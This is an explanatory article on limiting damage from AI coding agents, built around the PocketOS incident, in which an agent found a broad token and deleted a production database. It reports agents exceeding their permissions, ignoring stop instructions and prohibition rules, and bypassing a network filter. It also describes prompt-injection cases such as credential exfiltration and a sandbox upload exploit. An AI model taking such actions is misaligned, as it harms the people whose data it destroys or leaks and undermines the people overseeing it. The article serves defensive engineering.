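A separate backup covers both routes, because it can be restored however the original was lost. PocketOS had such a backup, but it was three months old. With a nightly copy in an account the agent had no login for, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings.

| Safeguard | Did it cover this path on 24 April? | Could the agent have taken another route? | Effect if it had held |
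|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | In part; the quoted rule was about git commands | Yes, instructions don't block any route | Prevents the deletion |
| Token stored out of reach | No | Yes, with another credential on the machine | Prevents this request |
| Token limited to staging | No; the token covered the whole account | Yes, with a broader token | Prevents this request |
| Separate environments | No; the token worked in all of them | Yes, with any credential for production | Prevents the deletion |
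| Approval | Not at Railway; unknown in Cursor | Yes, if the check covers only some programs | Prevents the deletion if the person spots the mistake |
| Delayed deletion | No; only in the dashboard | Yes, with an SQL command inside the database | Makes the loss repairable after a short outage |
| Separate backup | Yes, but it was three months old | Only with a login for the backup account | Makes the loss repairable, apart from the newest data |

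### Would any one of them have been enough?

Each of these safeguards would have stopped the incident only if it had worked perfectly on the path this incident took, and only if "stopped" includes repairing the damage. PocketOS had instructions, separate environments and a separate backup, and none of them prevented the disruption. Delayed deletion and a fresh backup would have made the incident much less serious, but the rental firms would still have lost access to their bookings for a while.

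The claim also assumes that the agent would have given up when blocked, but this incident suggests otherwise. When a credential mismatch blocked it, the agent searched the machine for a token. If Railway had refused that token, the agent might have asked the developer for help or searched again. If it found another working credential in three runs out of ten, narrowing the first token's scope would prevent 70% of such deletions, although it appears to prevent all of them when only one incident is traced.

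A further difficulty is hindsight. Once the path is known, every safeguard on it looks equally valuable, but PocketOS had to choose its safeguards before it knew the path. Imagine that an engineer there had listed five equally likely ways to lose the production data:

- an agent deletes the volume with a stray token
- a person deletes the wrong volume
- an agent runs a destructive SQL command
- a faulty update script empties a table
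- a disk fails

Moving the stray token deals with one of the five routes. Delayed deletion on every interface deals with the first two, and a nightly backup in a separate account makes the damage from all five repairable. The routes won't be equally likely in practice, but the exercise shows why a safeguard needs testing against the routes an incident didn't take as well as the one it did.

Some of the criticism could have been made before the incident. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the request would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Its page on backups said that wiping a volume deletes all of them, as Crane points out. A customer who read both could have worked out that one request would destroy the database and every backup made with Railway's own feature. Railway had further warning, because antjanlaban had reported the same accident on its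 forum eleven days earlier. The remedy, delayed deletion (also called soft deletion), was already familiar in the industry. The software company Atlassian had committed to "universal 'soft deletes' across all systems" after an outage of its own.

The token's account-wide scope was harder to see in advance. Crane says nothing warned him about it when he created the token, and Abdelwahab largely agrees that the choice was unclear.

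### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, hadn't read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as an admission on the record, and many reports repeated it.

A language model produces such an answer as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. The conversation already contained the rules, the deletion and a demand for an explanation, so an apology listing broken rules was a likely continuation whatever the cause. The model wasn't reading from a stored record of its reasons. The answer also presents a rule about git commands as if it covered volumes. A short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, sensibly advises treating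 the details with caution because the chatbot reported some of them itself.

The confession is still useful for finding things to check. If the agent mistook the volume for a staging one, an instruction never to touch production would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent would have seemed to be following it. Anything the agent wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence of this mistake than what it wrote afterwards. Even better evidence would come from running the same task many times on a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time, and counting how often the agent attempts the deletion.

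Both companies confirm what the token allowed and how Railway's API responded. The conclusions about token scope, delayed deletion and backups are based on those facts, not on the confession.

### What Railway changed

Within a week, Railway made volume deletions through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as they already were in the dashboard. It also delayed deleting the backups. With these changes, the agent would still have found the token and sent the request, and the database would still have gone offline, but Crane would have restored it that afternoon. The changes also protect people who make antjanlaban's mistake.

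An agent could still delete data through SQL. Railway's *Changelog* lists "Postgres PITR" (point-in-time recovery) under 15 May. This feature returns a database to its state at a chosen moment, so it could help customers who set it up before a destructive command runs. Railway's *Backups* page, which Crane had quoted, kept its warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups.

Railway changed its tokens less. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how customers choose a token's scope, but making the choice clearer doesn't add a narrower token. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau, a customer worried about agents deleting production data, asked for a read-only token and learned that there was none. The accepted answer was to instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, the kind of safeguard that failed at PocketOS. Railway has also introduced access groups,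 which limit the projects a team member can see, but it notes that they don't affect what a workspace token can reach. A company may be able to restrict a token indirectly by creating it from an account with few permissions, since a token inherits the role of the user who creates it, according to a reply to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access*.

Railway would prefer agents to use its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to online services. With Railway's server, the user chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly and aren't stored in a file on the machine. These are real improvements, but an agent that finds an ordinary token on the same machine can still ignore the server and call the API directly, as this one did. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he says that the server's fixed set of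 tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue".

### Who was responsible

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and thinks Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were part of its design and affected every customer. He complains that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands while its agents kept running them. In one of his examples, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. He says less about the role of PocketOS itself, which left a powerful token in a file the agent could read and went three months without making a separate backup.

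Others put the blame on the customer. One reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete volumes. Crane says nobody knowingly did, because he thought the token was only for domains. Abdelwahab points out that the request was properly authenticated and that Railway's API treated it like any other, but he also accepts that the API should have had an undo and that the token page steered people towards too much access.

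The trace shows what each party could have done, though not who was to blame. PocketOS could have moved the token and made nightly backups, the easiest measures available to anyone. Railway could have extended its 48-hour delay to the API, which would have protected all its customers, including those who had never thought about agents. Judging by the forum thread from 13 April, Railway also had the clearest warning, so its omission seems the hardest to excuse.

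Cursor's share is the hardest to judge. It depends on whether Cursor's advertised guardrails were switched on, whether they checked the request, and whether anyone approved it. Crane's post doesn't include this information, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

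## Deciding what to prevent and what to be able to repair

When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, it didn't make mistaken deletions any rarer, but it made each of them much less costly. Prevention and recovery affect different parts of the same calculation:

expected yearly loss = harmful events per year × average cost of each event

Preventive controls reduce the number of harmful events, and recovery controls reduce the average damage per event. Detective controls do neither by themselves, but recovery can't start until someone notices the damage, so its effectiveness depends largely on detection.

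### An example with assumed figures

Suppose a company's coding agents attempt 12 destructive actions a year, such as deleting a live database. A preventive control stops 90% of them, so an average of 1.2 a year take effect. Each action that takes effect costs the company $200,000, for an expected loss of $240,000 a year.

The company can afford one more control. It could buy a second preventive control that stops half the actions that get past the first. Or it could buy a recovery control that works 95% of the time and cuts the loss to $10,000, the cost of a short outage and some staff time. When recovery fails, the company loses the full $200,000, so the average cost of an event becomes (0.95 × $10,000) + (0.05 × $200,000), or $19,500.

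| Controls | Events per year | Average cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preventive control | 1.2 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Two preventive controls | 0.6 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| One preventive control and recovery | 1.2 | $19,500 | $23,400 |
| Two preventive controls and recovery | 0.6 | $19,500 | $11,700 |

This comparison favours recovery because recovery is assumed to work 95% of the time and the second preventive control only half the time. But recovery would still be the better choice if it worked just 53% of the time. To match recovery at 95%, the second preventive control would have to stop about 90% of the actions that the first one missed. That would be difficult, because actions that get past one check are often hard for the next one to catch too.

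Recovery also makes the worst outcome much rarer. The company suffers an unrepaired loss about every 20 months with two preventive controls, compared with about once in 17 years with one preventive control and recovery. But customers experience twice as many interruptions with the recovery option, so a hospital that can't tolerate even a ten-minute outage might reasonably choose prevention.

The table leaves out the money and staff time that the controls themselves require. A preventive control checks harmless commands as well as harmful ones. If the agents run 50,000 commands a year and the new control wrongly stops 1% of them, staff deal with 500 interruptions. At 15 minutes each, these take 125 hours. Backups cost money to store and test, but they rarely interrupt anyone's work.

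About half of the remaining $23,400 comes from the 5% of cases in which recovery fails. Raising the success rate to 99% would lower the total to $14,280, while halving the cost of a successful recovery would lower it only to $17,700. In this example, the company should therefore make restores more reliable before making them cheaper.

### Noticing the damage in time

The 95% success rate applies only if someone notices the damage while a good copy still exists. Suppose this happens only 80% of the time. Recovery then works in 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of cases, and the expected loss rises from $23,400 to $66,720 a year. An alert that always reached someone in time would save about $43,000 a year, although it wouldn't stop or repair any damage itself.

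Deleting a live database usually causes complaints within minutes. Corrupted data is harder to notice because the software keeps running. For example, an agent's script might round every price in the order records down to a whole dollar, and an accountant might not notice for 20 days. If the company keeps its backups for 14 days, every remaining backup contains the wrong prices. If an older copy survives, restoring all of it would remove 20 days of orders, so someone has to correct the prices while keeping the orders.

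*Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) lists fast detection among its requirements for systems designed around recovery. The system itself should detect a failure before it spreads, and expose and repair hidden errors before anything triggers them. For the company with the wrong prices, an automatic daily comparison of order totals with payments received would probably have caught the error within a day.

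### Which harms a company can repair

The calculation also assumes that the harm is repairable, which depends on what the agent did.

| Harm | What the company can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The data, if a copy survives | Changes since the last copy, unless another record of them exists |
| Corrupted data noticed late | The correct values, if a good copy or record survives | Decisions that people made using the wrong values |
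| Outage | The service | Sales and working time lost during the outage |
| Leaked secret | Control of the account, by replacing the password or token | The privacy of anything that someone has already copied |
| Sent message | Nothing, though a correction may limit the harm | The recipient's ignorance of what it said |
| Payment | Sometimes the money, through a refund or reversal | Money that the recipient has spent or won't return |

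*Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) compares software with buildings in an earthquake zone. Engineers in California have to make a building as durable as they can, because they can't put it back once it collapses. In software, it may be just as effective to let the building crumble and replace it milliseconds later, if nobody notices. Replacement works for an agent's mistakes inside the company's own systems, where the company can keep copies. Once a message, payment or leaked record has reached someone else, the company can't restore that person to an earlier state.

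People harmed by an attack or mistake can sometimes be compensated. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list compensation as one way to recover. Their examples are the cancellation of orders after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices, and free credit monitoring for people affected by a data breach. Cancelling an order nearly reverses it, at least if nobody has acted on it yet. Credit monitoring helps people notice fraud, but someone else still has their personal details.

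The damage from a leaked password is only partly repairable. Suppose an agent posts a database password in a public place at nine o'clock, and the company replaces it at eleven. Nobody can use the old password after eleven, but anyone who used it to copy customer records in those two hours still has them. The company also has to check whether anyone used the password to create another login, because that login may still work.

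If the 12 attempts in the worked example are data leaks instead of deletions, the backup leaves the expected loss at $240,000, because restoring the company's data does not remove the copy someone else now has. A second preventive control that stops half of the remaining leaks still reduces the expected loss to $120,000.

Most companies face both kinds of harm. Suppose that 9 of the 12 attempts are deletions and 3 are leaks, that the first control stops 90% of each, and that each one that gets through costs $200,000 without recovery. With recovery, deletions cost the company $17,550 a year and leaks cost $60,000. Leaks are a quarter of the attempts but more than three quarters of the remaining loss. Another preventive control would save $30,000 a year if it halved the leaks, but less than $9,000 if it halved the deletions.

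The design of a service can make some harms repairable, as Railway's 48-hour delay does for deleted volumes. An email program that waits ten minutes before sending similarly lets people cancel a message. But no delay helps once a stranger has read a customer's records, so money that may no longer be needed to prevent deletions is better spent on preventing leaks.

### Recovery-oriented computing

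In the early 2000s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford argued that computer scientists had put too much effort into preventing failures and too little into repairing them. They called their approach recovery-oriented computing. David Patterson and colleagues explained its motivation and techniques in a Berkeley technical report in March 2002, and Armando Fox argued for it the same year in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*.

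Brown and Patterson started from the claim that hardware faults, software bugs and human mistakes will always happen. They cited a survey in which 65% of websites had suffered a customer-visible outage in the previous six months. They also gave the example of Google, which then ran about 8,000 machines in one cluster. A memory fault that affected only 1% of machines a year still caused more than one failure a week. A company with many coding agents faces the same problem, because a mistake that is rare for each agent may happen regularly across all of them.

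The quantitative argument uses availability, the fraction of time that a system works:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose a system runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes an average of 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or about 99%, which leaves roughly 87 hours of downtime a year. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, availability rises to 10,000 / 10,010, or about 99.9%. If they repair the system ten times faster instead, availability rises to 1,000 / 1,001, which is the same. As Candea and colleagues point out, a tenfold improvement in either time improves availability equally, so engineers can choose whichever is easier.

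Repair time is also easier to measure than time between failures. Fox notes that disk manufacturers quoted an average of 120 years between failures, which few customers could check because it would take many years of operation. Repairs take hours or days, so a customer can time one. Similarly, showing that an agent's preventive control almost never fails may take thousands of realistic harmful commands, but a company can simply restore a copy of its database and time it.

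Fox also argues that a series of short outages does less harm than one long one. In April 2002, a 280-minute outage affected most of eBay's services and made the news. One six-minute outage a week would have given eBay about the same availability over a year, but each would have affected far fewer users. Candea and colleagues cite a study in which, of two sites with equal availability, users perceived the one that failed more often but was repaired faster as more available.

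The argument has limits when the failure is an agent's mistake. Availability measures only time, so a data leak that causes no downtime doesn't affect it. The formula also doesn't distinguish a restore that loses a day of orders from one that loses nothing. Candea and colleagues were mostly concerned with temporary faults in internet services, which a restart usually clears, but restarting a server doesn't bring back a deleted database. Fox describes the project's work on an undo feature for a mail server, which is closer to what a company needs after an agent's mistake.

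Deciding how far to involve people in repairs is also difficult. In *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, a summary of the project, Fox gives the best availability achieved in practice as 99.999%, by the US telephone system. That allows about five minutes of downtime a year, a limit he considers impossible to meet if people have to take part in every operational decision. Most companies don't need that level of availability, but one that does can't wait for someone to read an email before a restore begins.

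All of these researchers wanted to keep prevention. Brown and Patterson describe recovery as a backstop for failures that get past ordinary defences, and say that good prevention reduces how often anyone needs it. They also warn that recovery software is often untested or faulty, so they want companies to test it during normal operation and give staff realistic "fire-drill" exercises. Because recovery can fail too, *Recovery-oriented computing* (Candea, Brown and colleagues, 2004) recommends several lines of defence for managing failures. The same reasoning supports having both delayed deletion and a separate backup, provided they don't fail for the same reason.

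### Where recovery fits in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for organisations of any size. In version 2.0, the current one, NIST (2024) divides security work into six functions called Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern covers strategy and responsibility, and Identify covers understanding what an organisation has and what could go wrong with it. The other four are closer to the controls around a coding agent:

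| Function | Its purpose | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Make harmful events less likely or less damaging | Give the agent a token that can only read test data |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible incidents | Alert a colleague when the agent deletes a database |
| Respond | Contain an incident and manage it | Revoke the agent's token |
| Recover | Restore the affected systems and data | Restore the database and check that the orders are complete |

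Recover is one of the six functions in NIST's framework, and NIST says their order doesn't indicate their importance. It advises organisations to work on all six at once and to be ready to respond and recover at all times.

The functions don't correspond exactly to prevention and recovery. Creating, protecting and testing backups comes under Protect, because an organisation has to do it before an incident. Recover includes checking that a backup is intact before using it and confirming that the restored systems work normally. A company that assigns Protect and Recover to different teams should therefore make sure that the recovery team has tried restoring the backups.

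Respond includes containment, which a simple choice between prevention and recovery leaves out. Containment can limit a harm that nobody can repair. If an agent is sending customer records to an outside address, cutting its connection after the first hundred protects the remaining customers, though not those hundred. NIST's companion guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), aims to reduce both the number and the impact of incidents, which are the two parts of the expected-loss calculation.

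NIST is also adapting the framework for AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) write in a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that containment becomes more important because incidents started by AI can move faster than people do. They think the methods stay the same, but those methods can be hard to apply in time. PocketOS's database was gone in nine seconds, and only an automatic limit could have contained a deletion that fast.

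The draft also warns that recovery from an AI incident "may not be straightforward". In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from a backup or replaces credentials, but in the most complicated ones it may have to retrain the model. A company that uses another firm's coding agent will usually face the simpler repairs, because the damage is to its own files and databases. NIST still listed the profile as a draft when it published the *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* in August 2026.

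### Does easy recovery make people careless?

A developer who knows that every deletion is reversible may read the agent's commands less carefully or leave it to work unattended. Sagan's concern that people take more risks when they feel safer is reasonable here.

Fox sees the same change in behaviour as a benefit. If operators can undo their mistakes, they can try new solutions without fear of permanent damage, and trainees can learn by making mistakes and recovering from them. He gives no figures for how often people make mistakes with and without undo, so his argument doesn't show how large either effect is.

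The worked example shows how much carelessness it would take to cancel the benefit of recovery. If all the harms are deletions, recovery reduces the expected loss from $240,000 to $23,400. Attempts would have to rise more than tenfold, from 12 a year to over 120, before the company was worse off than without recovery. But if a quarter of the attempts are leaks, recovery reduces the loss only to $77,550, and slightly more than three times as many attempts would cancel the benefit. People who relax because deletions are reversible may also pay less attention to actions that aren't.

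A company could also make the mistake deliberately, by removing its preventive control because it now has backups. All 12 deletions a year would then take effect, at an average cost of $19,500 each, or $234,000 in total. That is almost as much as the company lost with prevention alone, and its customers would have an average of one outage a month.

The company can still benefit from recovery by relaxing its checks only where it has tested the repair. For example, it might let an agent delete files freely in a project that keeps every earlier version, while still restricting what the agent can send, spend or publish. It should also record every restore as an incident, even one that takes ten minutes. Otherwise nobody may ask why the agent deleted the database, and the company might not be able to undo the agent's next mistake of the same kind.

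## Limiting what an agent can reach

A company can't undo a leak of customer records, so it has to prevent one. Telling the agent not to send the records makes a leak less likely, but the agent is still able to send them. The company can remove that ability by blocking the agent's access to the records or to anywhere it could send them.

### How well agents follow instructions

Most coding agents read a file of standing instructions that developers keep with their code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared such files with 6,541 changes that agents had made in 268 public projects. Agents complied with the 2,053 checkable instructions 59.8% of the time on average. They tended to follow a given instruction either always or never.

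Prohibitions matter most for safety. *Harness-IF* (2026) found that agents broke rules that forbid or cap an action 20.8% of the time, about as often as they neglected rules that require one. The results were much worse in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), which tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. When a rule required the agent to refuse the work or hand it to a person, none of the four ever did so. They had rarely opened the file containing the rules, but even when the prohibition was quoted to them, three still never refused and the fourth refused at most 10% of the time. These rules were probably harder to follow than most because they conflicted with the task the user had just set.

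Agents can also stay within a limit without being told to, because they have no reason to cross it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested whether four coding agents given a one-page rules file would cross several security boundaries. They rarely tried. When a neutral file replaced the rules and nothing enforced the boundary, agents crossed it in only 4 of 60 runs. A company that writes a rule and then sees few violations therefore can't assume that the rule prevented them. A rate of 4 in 60 would still produce about 67 crossings in 1,000 runs.

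Training and classifiers are more reliable than a rules file, but they too make unwanted actions less likely rather than impossible. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that on one benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. Attackers who had 100 attempts and adapted them to the model's responses succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

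These defences are weakest when the harmful request seems to come from the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the colleague gave it to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude leaked the credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have done the same, and that there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. It concluded that only limits on the files an agent can read and the addresses it can contact work in this situation, because they apply regardless of intent.

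### File access

The simplest file limit confines the agent to one project's folder, so it can't read passwords stored elsewhere in the user's files or delete another project by mistake. A company can also limit what the agent does inside the folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, offers read-only access, access that allows editing but not deletion, and full access.

*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent can read the original code but can't change it. The agent works on a copy, and a person collects the results at the end of the day. A destructive command can then ruin the copy and a day's work, but not the original.

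Many sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project but write only inside it, which prevents tampering but not the disclosure of secrets. In the February exercise, a limit on either reading the credentials or sending them could have stopped the leak, but a sandbox that lets the agent read them leaves only the network limit.

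File rules have a further weakness, which *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes as a gap between names and objects. A rule allows a name, such as a file path, but another program later looks up which file that name refers to. For example, a link can give a protected file a second, harmless-looking name. The software has to identify the actual file before applying the rule, and then make sure it opens that same file.

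Even a perfectly enforced limit on file access leaves the project itself exposed. An agent that is allowed to edit code can also edit a test or build script, which the developer will later run outside the sandbox with full permissions. Commey's design holds some of these changes for approval, but no fixed rule can distinguish a harmful change to a build script from a useful one.

File limits take more work to set up when a project's settings, shared libraries and test data are scattered around the machine. The developer has to find each one and add it to the permitted list, or the agent will fail in confusing ways.

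### Network access

A network limit is usually an allowlist, a short list of addresses that the agent may contact. It stops the agent from sending data to addresses that aren't on the list, including data it should never have been able to read. It also prevents some deletions, because an agent that can't contact the hosting firm can't ask it to delete anything.

The list protects only the paths it covers. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot, although nobody had attacked the agent. It did so through the system that looks up internet addresses, which the network filter didn't cover.

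Data can also leave through an address that is on the allowlist. Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's own service, so its allowlist included that service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter checked the destination and let the upload through, although Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly".

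Anthropic now thinks of each address on the list as permission to use everything the service there can do. It fixed the problem with a second check that lets a request through only if it carries the token issued for that session, so the agent can reach only the user's own account. For any permitted service that stores files or messages for many customers, a company can ask whether the agent could use it to reach somebody else's account.

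Network limits get in the way of ordinary work because programmers constantly download other people's code. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks. The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks required downloads from a total of 30 domains. The allowlist had 205 entries chosen for developers in general, but it included only 9 of those domains. Even so, the network limit alone made just one task impossible, because the agents could find equivalent files for the rest at permitted addresses. A general allowlist may therefore be more practical than its coverage suggests, though every extra entry adds another route by which data could leave.

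### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The mechanisms that enforce file and network limits differ mainly in how much of the computer the agent shares with other software.

An operating-system sandbox restricts an ordinary process using features built into the operating system. It adds little overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time for its sandbox. However, such sandboxes often cover only some of an agent's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Claude Code can also retry a command outside the sandbox if the user approves, or without asking if an existing rule allows it.

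A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel flaw can let an agent escape. It therefore recommends stronger isolation for agents that run code they generate, with a new sandbox for each session so that nothing carries over from one user to the next.

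A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. The set-up in *Steerability via constraints* uses a container when the user and the agent both need the graphics processor, and a virtual machine for full isolation. Both send their traffic through the same network gate, so the virtual machine's stronger isolation doesn't prevent data from leaking through that gate.

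Anthropic chose a different design for each of its products:

| Design | Where Anthropic uses it | What the agent can damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service | The container, which lasts for one session | No access to the user's own files and no lasting workspace |
| Operating-system sandbox with approvals | Claude Code, for developers | The local project folder | The user has to understand shell commands |
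| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork, for office workers | The folders that the user selects | A full virtual machine has to start |

The choice depended partly on the users. A developer can usually tell what a command will do before approving it, but an office worker often can't, so Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't rely on the user's judgement.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every write, command or network connection, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent works largely without interruption, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This is much more convenient for developers and probably helps them pay attention to the remaining prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

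A sandbox also has to be in force before anything dangerous happens. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A malicious project could therefore run code on the machine before the user had agreed to anything. The fix was to delay processing the settings until the user answers.

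Companies install security software on their employees' computers to detect attacks, but Cowork's virtual machine isolated the agent so well that this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Because strong isolation can block detection, a company that adopts it should plan how to monitor activity inside the isolated environment before deploying the agent.

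The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable. At first, the program that runs the agent was inside the machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved that program outside, where it can help the user fix the fault, but the code that the agent writes still runs inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach. It also moved local MCP servers outside, which gives them the same access as other software on the user's computer.

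In all three products, the well-established isolation software held, and the parts that failed were Anthropic's own additions, such as the network filter. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Anthropic's account "a fantastic overview" because makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for others to judge how far to trust them. However, Anthropic is describing its own products, and outsiders can't check the usage figures.

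### Separate production accounts

A company can keep its live systems in a separate account from the one its agents use. A mistaken deletion then affects only test systems, even if the agent has full permissions in the test account. The separation still protects the live systems if the sandbox's address list contains errors, because the hosting firm would reject a test-account token sent to the live account.

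*Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies a similar idea within Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The sandboxes run in their own area, which has no permissions over the rest of the system, and a separate rule rejects any change an agent tries to make to the parts that control that agent.

Separate accounts, like the separate environments at PocketOS, fail if the agent finds a credential for the live system. They also don't protect the live system from faults in the code that the agent writes. If the company's release process copies that code to the live system every night, a faulty update script will reach the live database without the agent logging in to it.

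The main drawback of confining an agent to a test account is that it can't investigate problems that occur only with real data. Copying the live data into the test account solves this but exposes customers' records to every agent that works there. Invented data is safer, though it may not reproduce the problem.

Another compromise is to give the agent read-only access to the live database. Anthropic says a company can deploy such an agent far more widely than one with write access. Read-only access prevents deletion and corruption, but the agent can still leak whatever it reads, so it also needs strict limits on network access.

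### Narrow, short-lived tokens outside the sandbox

The limits described so far restrict where the agent works. A token determines what the agent can do on an online service, and the risk depends on the token's scope, its lifetime and where the company stores it.

Fixed API keys are the most common kind of credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes them as coarse in scope and valid until someone remembers to replace them. An alternative is workload identity, in which a running program proves what it is and receives credentials that soon expire. This identifies the program but not the person or task it is working for, and the paper concludes that no type of credential is sufficient alone.

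A short lifetime is most useful against forgotten tokens. The token that PocketOS's agent found would almost certainly have been useless if it had expired an hour after its creation. But a short lifetime does little to limit a token issued for the current task, which still needs a narrow scope.

The company can also keep the token where the agent can't read it. In the design that *Caging the Agents* (2026) proposes for healthcare, a separate program called a credential proxy holds all the keys:

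1. The agent sends a request to the proxy without a key.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the key and forwards it to the service.
4. The proxy returns the service's answer to the agent.

An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. Before adopting this design, the organisation found keys scattered through settings files on its agents' machines.

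*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a product that adds each API key only to requests for the service the key belongs to, so an agent can't use the product to send the key to another address. The evaluation checked this from inside the sandbox and also searched for the keys where programs usually store them. The product's seller ran the evaluation, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

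Hiding a token doesn't reduce its permissions. If the proxy holds a key that can delete every database in the account and accepts deletion requests, the agent can still delete them all without seeing the key. The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it holds all the keys, and it is the kind of custom component that failed at Anthropic. A proxy is worth having when it reduces the number of places that contain keys, but the keys should still have narrow permissions.

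The remaining work is mostly administrative. Someone has to connect each service to the proxy, decide which permissions each task needs, and deal with tokens that expire during a long job. Putting a key where the agent can read it is easier, and Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that many development frameworks guide developers to do so.

### How much work agents can still do

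Davidovich, Amar and colleagues measured the combined effect of several limits. Under their strictest policy, agents were restricted to the network allowlist, could write only to a small set of folders and had no administrator rights. Every combination of model and agent software completed fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16% to 167% more to run. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completed tasks but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, and its cost rose by only 21%.

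Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something that the policy forbids. On the other 82, the average success rate was:

| Policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No limits | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| No administrator rights, network allowlist, mostly read-only files | 65.1% |

Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The network and file limits, with some further restrictions on privileges, added only 1.8 points to the loss on average, which is little to give up for protection against leaks. A company that finds the full set too restrictive could perhaps give the agent administrator rights inside a disposable virtual machine and keep the network limit outside it, where the agent can't change it.

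The loss was also predictable. More than four fifths of the additional failures were in 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, and success hardly changed in the 50 tasks where it still worked. A company can therefore run a few known solutions under its planned limits before involving an agent, to see which break.

Agents seldom gave up when they met a limit. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs of two tasks and attributed nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code because the agent couldn't download it. These workarounds were harmless, but the study didn't measure how well its policy would stop harmful ones. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the limits, so a short explanation might save some effort. An instruction is suitable here because the limits still apply if the agent ignores it.

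### Testing several limits against 74 attacks

Commey tested a defence by assuming that an attacker had already taken control of the agent. He built a design in which the agent runs in a sandbox and can contact only one program, the broker. The broker works out which file, program or address each request actually refers to, then carries out the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. Any program the broker starts runs in its own sandbox under the same policy.

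He ran 74 attacks against this design and against simpler ones:

| Configuration | Blocked | Held for a person | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Allowlist of permitted actions | 8 | 0 | 66 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 |
| Broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 49 | 13 | 12 |
| Full design | 58 | 14 | 2 |

The command sandbox, which resembled those in current products, stopped only 10 of the 66 attacks that had got past the allowlist. It confined the commands the agent started but not the agent's own process, and it let those commands read any file and change anything in the project. All eight attacks that planted something for the developer's own tools to run later succeeded against it.

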